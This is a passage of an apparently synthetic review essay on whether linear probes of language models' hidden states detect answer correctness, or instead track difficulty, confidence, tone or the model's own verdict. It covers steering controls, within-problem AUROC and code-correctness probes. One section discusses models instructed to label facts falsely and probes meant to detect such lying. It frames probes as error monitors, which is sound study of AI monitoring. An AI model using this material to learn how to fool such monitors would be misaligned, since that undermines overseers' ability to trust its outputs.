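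Shortcuts that minimal pairs remove may also raise scores on the practical task. In the ordinary training data, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one was always model-written, so authorship matched correctness exactly. With these data, the best set-up chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time on BigCodeBench, where guessing would give 25%. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the same set-up to the MBPP+ benchmark, the score for Mistral-7B fell from 73.5% to 36.3%. A shortcut specific to BigCodeBench could explain this drop, but so could the different kinds of problem in the two benchmarks.

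The researchers tried to control for style by having a language model rewrite the faulty programs without changing how they failed. But they rewrote only the faulty programs, so the rewriting model's style became a new sign that a program was faulty. A fair control would rewrite the correct programs too.

### Pushing the model in random directions

Steering experiments test whether a direction affects what the model does. Any large change to the hidden states can disrupt a model, so the usual control is to make equally large changes in random directions.

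Sahoo and colleagues pushed Qwen3-14B from one reasoning type towards another on questions it had got wrong. It then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, which gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

This result provides no evidence that the direction matters, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. It used at most 15 questions, so 40% means six or fewer. Even if the chosen direction had outperformed all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or about 0.048.

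The results for code conflict. Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder along its correctness direction while it wrote programs, and measured the share of programs that passed their tests.

| Intervention | Share passing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Ten random directions, average | 0.429 |
| Towards passing | 0.388 |
| Towards failing | 0.298 |

Steering the model towards failing code did far more harm than steering it in a random direction, so the direction clearly affects the model's output. But steering towards passing code didn't help. The researchers suggest that programs fail for many different reasons, and one direction can't fix them all. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that steering worked both ways in two other code models.

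Lee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. Steering in one direction raised its multiple-choice accuracy above all ten random controls, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it below all ten, with a difference of 0.058 between the extremes. General disruption of the model can't explain both effects, but style could, because a direction that made the model favour denials could also raise its TruthfulQA score.

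Kazei's experiments on refusals show that a direction can pass these controls and still represent tone. A second probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or give a wrong answer, and it beat the best classifier given only the question by 7.4 points. Adding a vector along a version of this direction, slightly smaller than the hidden state itself, raised the share of previously wrong answers that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%. Random vectors of similar size had no such effect.

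Yet the ten words the direction promoted most were all forms of "as", the first word of Qwen's phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". Breaking the direction into simpler features revealed hedging, politeness and apology. Only 30% of the pushed answers became actual refusals, and the rest still answered the question. The direction affects how the model starts its answer and has little to do with what it knows. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

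### Tone and other features without a control

None of these studies tested whether a correctness probe still works when tone is held constant. Lee and colleagues controlled for length, and Di Cicco controlled for prompt length. Rathmayr and colleagues also scored tasks and writers separately, but note that they did not isolate other features. Kazei's baselines cover the question's wording but not the answer's, and the refusal experiments show that a hidden state can predict an answer's tone before the model writes the first word. The studies of code avoid hedging and politeness only because programs rarely contain them.

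Layout has received only slightly more attention. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that ending a prompt with a full stop instead of a colon barely changed the truth directions. This result is reassuring for short statements, but it doesn't cover headings, lists or a neat final line in a long answer.

A control for tone would not be difficult to build. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to correct and incorrect explanations. The researchers swapped words such as "might" and "definitely" and checked that the edits did not create differences in length. The same could be done with Sadasivan's cooking answers. If adding "definitely" raised the probe's score about as much as including the right facts did, this would support the idea that the probe detects a confident style. The AUROC among answers with the same tone would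 measure the remaining signal. A complication is that the model would be reading edited answers rather than writing its own, and Lee and colleagues' direction for supplied answers fell to chance on answers the model had written itself.

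## Whether the signal is correctness, difficulty or the model's own opinion

A probe can pass every control for length and tone without detecting correctness. In most datasets, the right answers also tend to be the ones that respond to easy questions, that the model gave with high probability, and that it would call right if asked. None of these properties is a surface feature, and all three help predict mistakes. But a probe that relies on them will tend to miss confident errors on questions the model usually handles well, which are the errors a monitor is most needed to catch.

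### Predicting success before there is an answer

Probes can predict a model's mistakes before it has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used difference-of-means probes on the hidden state at the last token of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These embeddings hold no information about the model under test. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

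| Test questions | Probe | Classifier given only the text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe did much better on most of the other datasets. The probe seems to have found something about the model's own knowledge, while the text classifier had learned which trivia topics are hard. Asking the model for its confidence was usually worse than either method, but for Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic it scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

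The extreme scores suggest that the probe detects how familiar a question's subject is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A. A. Milne also scored very high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions answered with "I don't know" scored at the low end, below those answered with a wrong guess. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction may represent confidence. Because they counted "I don't know" as wrong, predicting abstention also raised the probe's AUROC for the models that abstained.

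They also suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions, because transfer to GSM8K failed. The good results on simple arithmetic make this unlikely. Transfer may instead have failed because GSM8K problems take several steps, and a model may have little information at the start about whether it will get them all right. The prompt may also have contributed, since the models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which is low for models of this kind when they write out their reasoning.

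*LLMs Encode Their Failures* adds that the difficulty such probes detect is specific to the model. It differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty and changes with how the model samples its answers. Much of the signal would therefore remain after controlling for human ratings. Comparing several answers by one model to the same question is a more reliable control.

### Two problems and twenty answers

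Suppose a model answers two programming problems ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe detects only which problem an answer belongs to, so it scores every answer to the easy problem 1 and every answer to the hard one 0. Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs.

| Right answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Pairs | Order of the scores |
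|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Reversed |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC over all the answers, called the pooled AUROC, is

(81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

Within-problem AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. The probe gives both answers the same score in every pair, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe predicts very well which problems the model will tend to get wrong, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same problem.

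The difference is harder to notice in real test sets. With 175 problems of similar difficulty, only about one pair in 175 would come from the same problem, so a probe that ordered those pairs at random would lose almost nothing in pooled AUROC. A probe that detects correctness also gains on pairs from different problems, but we can't tell from the pooled AUROC which kind of probe we have.

### Right programs and problems the model can solve

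Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured both kinds of AUROC for two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, then read each program and answered Yes or No to whether the program was correct. The researchers ran the programs' tests and trained probes to predict program correctness (whether the program passes) and verdict correctness (whether the model's answer matches the test result).

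They tested the probe under two kinds of data shift. In the benchmark shift, they trained it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the library-based tasks of BigCodeBench, or the reverse. In the language shift, they trained it on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in another of the three. No problem appeared in both training and testing.

A logistic-regression probe predicted program correctness well as long as the language stayed the same. Reading the hidden state at three different points shows where this success came from.

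| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the program, as the model writes it | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the prompt asking for a verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the program raised the pooled AUROC by just 0.004 over reading only the problem. This is very close to the invented example. (The first row's within-problem scores should be exactly 0.5, since all the programs for a problem share its text. Small numerical differences between runs probably broke the ties.)

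The results for gpt-oss are better evidence of a signal about the program itself. A within-problem AUROC of 0.78 can't come from difficulty, though it could come partly from length, because the comparison doesn't hold length constant. But much of the signal disappeared in a new language, where all the methods that scored individual programs had a within-problem AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 for both models, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81.

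One of these methods finds its direction from differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem, which removes difficulty from the training signal. It did no better than the others within problems, so difficulty in the training data isn't the only obstacle. The programs may also be hard to tell apart, because within-problem AUROC covers only problems with both passing and failing programs, and the failing programs for these may have subtler faults than those for problems where every program failed.

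Program-correctness probes transferred fairly well between benchmarks. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder and 0.575 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.688 and 0.649 for probes trained on BigCodeBench itself. Campos and colleagues attribute this largely to the probes detecting hard problems. Successful transfer can therefore come from a general difficulty signal as well as from a general correctness signal.

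### Why verdict probes failed on a new benchmark

Probes for verdict correctness did not transfer between benchmarks. For gpt-oss, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.829 on LiveCodeBench and 0.478 on BigCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480.

The published pass rates, acceptance rates and accuracies suggest an explanation for gpt-oss. From them we can calculate how often acceptances and rejections were each right, and how well we would do by always trusting acceptances and always doubting rejections.

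| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances that were right | 89% | 59% |
| Rejections that were right | 27% | 64% |
| AUROC of "trust acceptances, doubt rejections" | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| AUROC of the probe trained on LiveCodeBench | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The model solved about 80% of its LiveCodeBench attempts but rejected more than half of them, so its rejections were usually mistakes. A probe could score about 0.81 on that benchmark just by detecting whether the model was about to say Yes. On BigCodeBench, the same rule does slightly worse than guessing. These estimates use rates from one of the study's three data splits, while the probe's scores are averages over all three, so the close match between them is partly luck. Still, the simplest explanation is that the probe detected the model's verdict and learned how well that verdict predicted correctness on one benchmark.

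This shortcut can't explain Qwen3-Coder's 0.699, because the model's acceptances and rejections were about equally reliable on LiveCodeBench (76% and 74% right). It may help explain the failure on BigCodeBench, where only 46% of the model's acceptances were right. The LiveCodeBench data would give a probe no basis for rating acceptances as less reliable.

### A subspace that controls the verdict

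Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict, using a method that Jing Huang and colleagues had developed for question answering. It starts with two programs that the model judged correctly, a base and a source, with hidden states h_b and h_s. The researchers then replace part of the base's hidden state with the matching part of the source's:

h_b′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

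The matrix R has six orthonormal columns, which span a six-dimensional subspace. Training adjusts R until the model, continuing from h_b′, gives the source's verdict on the base program. This tests the subspace causally, because copying it changes the output.

A small probe then takes only the six numbers Rᵀh as input and estimates p, the probability that the verdict is Yes. It scores the verdict's reliability as |p − ½|. This score treats acceptances and rejections alike, so it can't take the shortcut of rating one kind of verdict as more reliable than the other.

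The subspace helped in one of the study's settings, when the programming language changed. There, the six-number probe predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were correct with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full hidden state and 0.643 for the probability the model gave its verdict. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61 with the same method, so the gain did not come from the small number of dimensions or the form of the score.

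But the subspace gave no significant advantage for gpt-oss, or for program correctness in either model. Even where it helped, its within-problem AUROC was about 0.62, the same as the ordinary probe's. The gain came from recognising problems on which Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were unreliable.

At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe on that subspace scored only 0.52 to 0.58 under language shift. A causal test can therefore confirm that a direction controls the model's verdict on an answer without showing that the direction helps to tell whether the model is right.

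### How much of the signal is confidence

Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty but not confidence, because a model can give high probability to one answer and low probability to another. One way to control for confidence is a partial correlation. If x is the probe's score, y is the outcome and z is confidence, the correlation between x and y that remains after removing z is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

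If a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with confidence, then the partial correlation between score and outcome, controlling for confidence, is (0.50 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. Confidence would account for almost all of the original correlation of 0.5.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models from six families. The probes estimated how badly a model would predict each next token of ordinary text. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between a probe's score and the prediction loss was 0.514. Controlling for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the length of its hidden state vector reduced the correlation to 0.289. Adding a control for how spread out the model's predictions were reduced it to 0.211. Across the 14 models, the first two controls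 removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%.

These figures can't be applied directly to correctness probes, because some of the overlap between loss and confidence is built into the target. The loss on a token is −log P(actual token), so when the model's most probable token is the actual one, the loss is an exact function of the confidence measure. Whether an answer is correct has no such built-in link to the model's highest probability. The study still shows that a probe's raw score can consist mostly of information already available from the output.

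The signal left after the control also differs greatly between models. In the Pythia family, three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads kept a partial correlation of only about 0.10, while six other configurations kept 0.21 to 0.38. In the Llama family, a clear signal remained in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. So two studies could disagree about whether probes add anything beyond confidence because they used different models.

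Carmichael also applied a probe trained on ordinary text to question answering. When the probe flagged 20% of the answers, it caught about one in eight of the errors that a confidence monitor had missed. This is weak support for its usefulness, since flagging 20% at random would catch about one in five of those errors on average.

### Probes against confidence on trivia

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Detection Without Correction*, using seven models and 500 TriviaQA questions. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, adjusted for answer length.

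| Model | Best probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

In Roy and colleagues' study, confidence scored higher than the probe for the five largest models, even though the researchers used the probe's best layer and its best position among the first five. But these probes were probably weaker than they could have been. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written an answer, their probe scored 0.630, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored 0.758 for the same model on TriviaQA. The prompts and questions differed, but Roy and colleagues also trained on far less data, at most 400 questions per fold compared with tens of thousands. Orgad and colleagues' probes beat a confidence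 measure on TriviaQA by 0.10 when applied to the words that state the answer. Roy and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to report confidence as a baseline, but it doesn't establish that probes detect nothing beyond confidence.

A probe that is less accurate than the model's confidence may still add information that confidence lacks. Two scores can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, in which case combining them would help. Roy and colleagues recommend combining a probe with confidence but did not test the combination.

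They also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction. They tested six step sizes in both directions, at one layer and just before the answer. None of the 42 combinations of model and step size corrected any wrong answers.

A null result is expected if the direction represents difficulty or confidence, because making a model more confident doesn't supply the name of a film director it has never learned. But a correctness direction might also fail this test, since a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. It is still surprising that steering corrected no answers at all, because even random disturbances should occasionally change a wrong answer to a right one. A count of how often steering changed the answer at all would make the result easier to interpret.

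Some measures of uncertainty are weak baselines to compare with probes. Campos and colleagues tested EigenScore, which uses hidden states to measure how much several sampled answers differ. Its AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem was 0.504, compared with 0.877 for the average probability of a Yes verdict.

### When the model rejects its own right answer

A probe may also detect whether the model would judge an answer correct. Separating this judgement from actual correctness requires cases where the two disagree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered each mathematics problem and each question about film actors eight times. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether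 each was correct. Lu kept only pairs where the model gave a clear Yes or No probability for both answers.

Lu fitted a difference-of-means direction to hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it, using only correctness labels. Every question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so difficulty could not produce this direction. Yet when Lu applied a direction fitted on mathematics to films, or the reverse, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected. This happened in all eight tests, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for ranking the wrong answers higher.

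A simple model shows how correctness labels can give this result. Let a right answer shift the hidden state by c and a wrong one by −c, and let endorsement shift it by j and rejection by −j. In most cases the two agree, so a direction fitted to right and wrong answers is close to c + j. On the cases where they disagree, the average score of endorsed wrong answers minus that of rejected right answers is

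2(j − c)·(j + c) = 2(‖j‖² − ‖c‖²)

The probe follows endorsement whenever j is longer than c. The result for negated statements has the same form, with association in place of endorsement.

Lu also separated the correctness and endorsement directions by averaging over all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected. The endorsement direction transferred between mathematics and films with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored 0.17 to 0.44 on the cases of disagreement, which is below chance. The pattern held after Lu removed the part of the scores that the answers' probability and length could predict, so endorsement is not just token confidence.

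These results don't show that the probe detects something unrelated to correctness, because the disagreements include only cases where the model misjudged its answer. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, the estimate is right 80% of the time, and the model endorses an answer whenever the estimate is positive. Every endorsed wrong answer then has a higher estimate than every rejected right one. A probe that reads the estimate perfectly would score 0 for correctness on these cases, even though it predicts correctness well overall.

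The same selection may explain why the correctness direction scores below chance. Lu's separation treats endorsement as Yes or No, but the underlying estimate varies by degree. Among endorsed answers, right ones probably have higher estimates than wrong ones, so the fitted "correctness" direction still contains some endorsement. The study does establish that these probes share the model's mistakes about its own answers, which is a serious limitation for a monitor whether the signal is called correctness or opinion.

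### Instructions to give the wrong answer

Telling a model to lie is another way to separate truth from what the model says. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models factual statements and asked for "True" or "False" under an honest prompt, a neutral prompt or a dishonest prompt that told the model to assess each statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct label for 97% of plain statements under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one.

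Linear probes could predict the label the instructions called for under all three prompts. Long and colleagues infer that the model still represents the facts when it lies, and that later layers change which word it outputs. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the dishonest prompt, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so the test can't distinguish a truth probe with its weights reversed from a probe that detects which word the model is about to write. Either would predict the label perfectly.

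A better test would be to train a probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the dishonest one. The probe's AUROC for the truth of the statements should stay near 1 if the probe detects truth and fall towards 0 if it detects the planned output. Ying and colleagues' factual probes scored about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying, which is not close to either value.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The average features under honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same, with a cosine above 0.95. In Llama, the average features under the dishonest prompt differed sharply from these between about layers 10 and 16. A few features were active under one instruction and almost inactive under the other, which the researchers interpret as a flip in the model's representation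 of truth.

However, they averaged over true and false statements, which removes most of the information about whether any particular statement is true. The remaining difference may mainly represent the instruction to lie. That could be useful for detecting deception, but whether a truth direction reverses is a separate question.

### Mistakes the model has learned

The hardest errors to detect may be those that follow from a regularity in the training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 invented people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of the profiles and tested whether several methods, including linear probes, could detect false answers.

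Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but nearly all did much worse when ρ reached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught these profiles to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The reason is easiest to see for a person who was not in the training data. With ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible cities, guessing the city that goes with the surname is right with probability

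0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901

A model that has learned the pattern will confidently guess that each person follows it. The exceptions are random, and the model's hidden states contain no information about which people they are. So no probe can distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones better than chance, however many labels it is trained on.

Ordinary facts aren't random in this way, so Wang and colleagues also tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they found the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question or those named in the model's usual answer, and calculated the share that mention both. They sorted the questions into five groups by this share. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detection method, including linear probes, got worse as the share rose, and in the top group most methods did little better than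 guessing.

The five groups may differ in other ways. When the names in a question and an answer often appear together, a wrong answer may also be closer to the right one, and so harder to detect for reasons unrelated to spurious patterns. But the result fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes had trouble recognising questions on which a model kept repeating one wrong answer. Sampling more answers would not expose such errors either. Wang and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence and their agreement across ten attempts both rose with the ratio.
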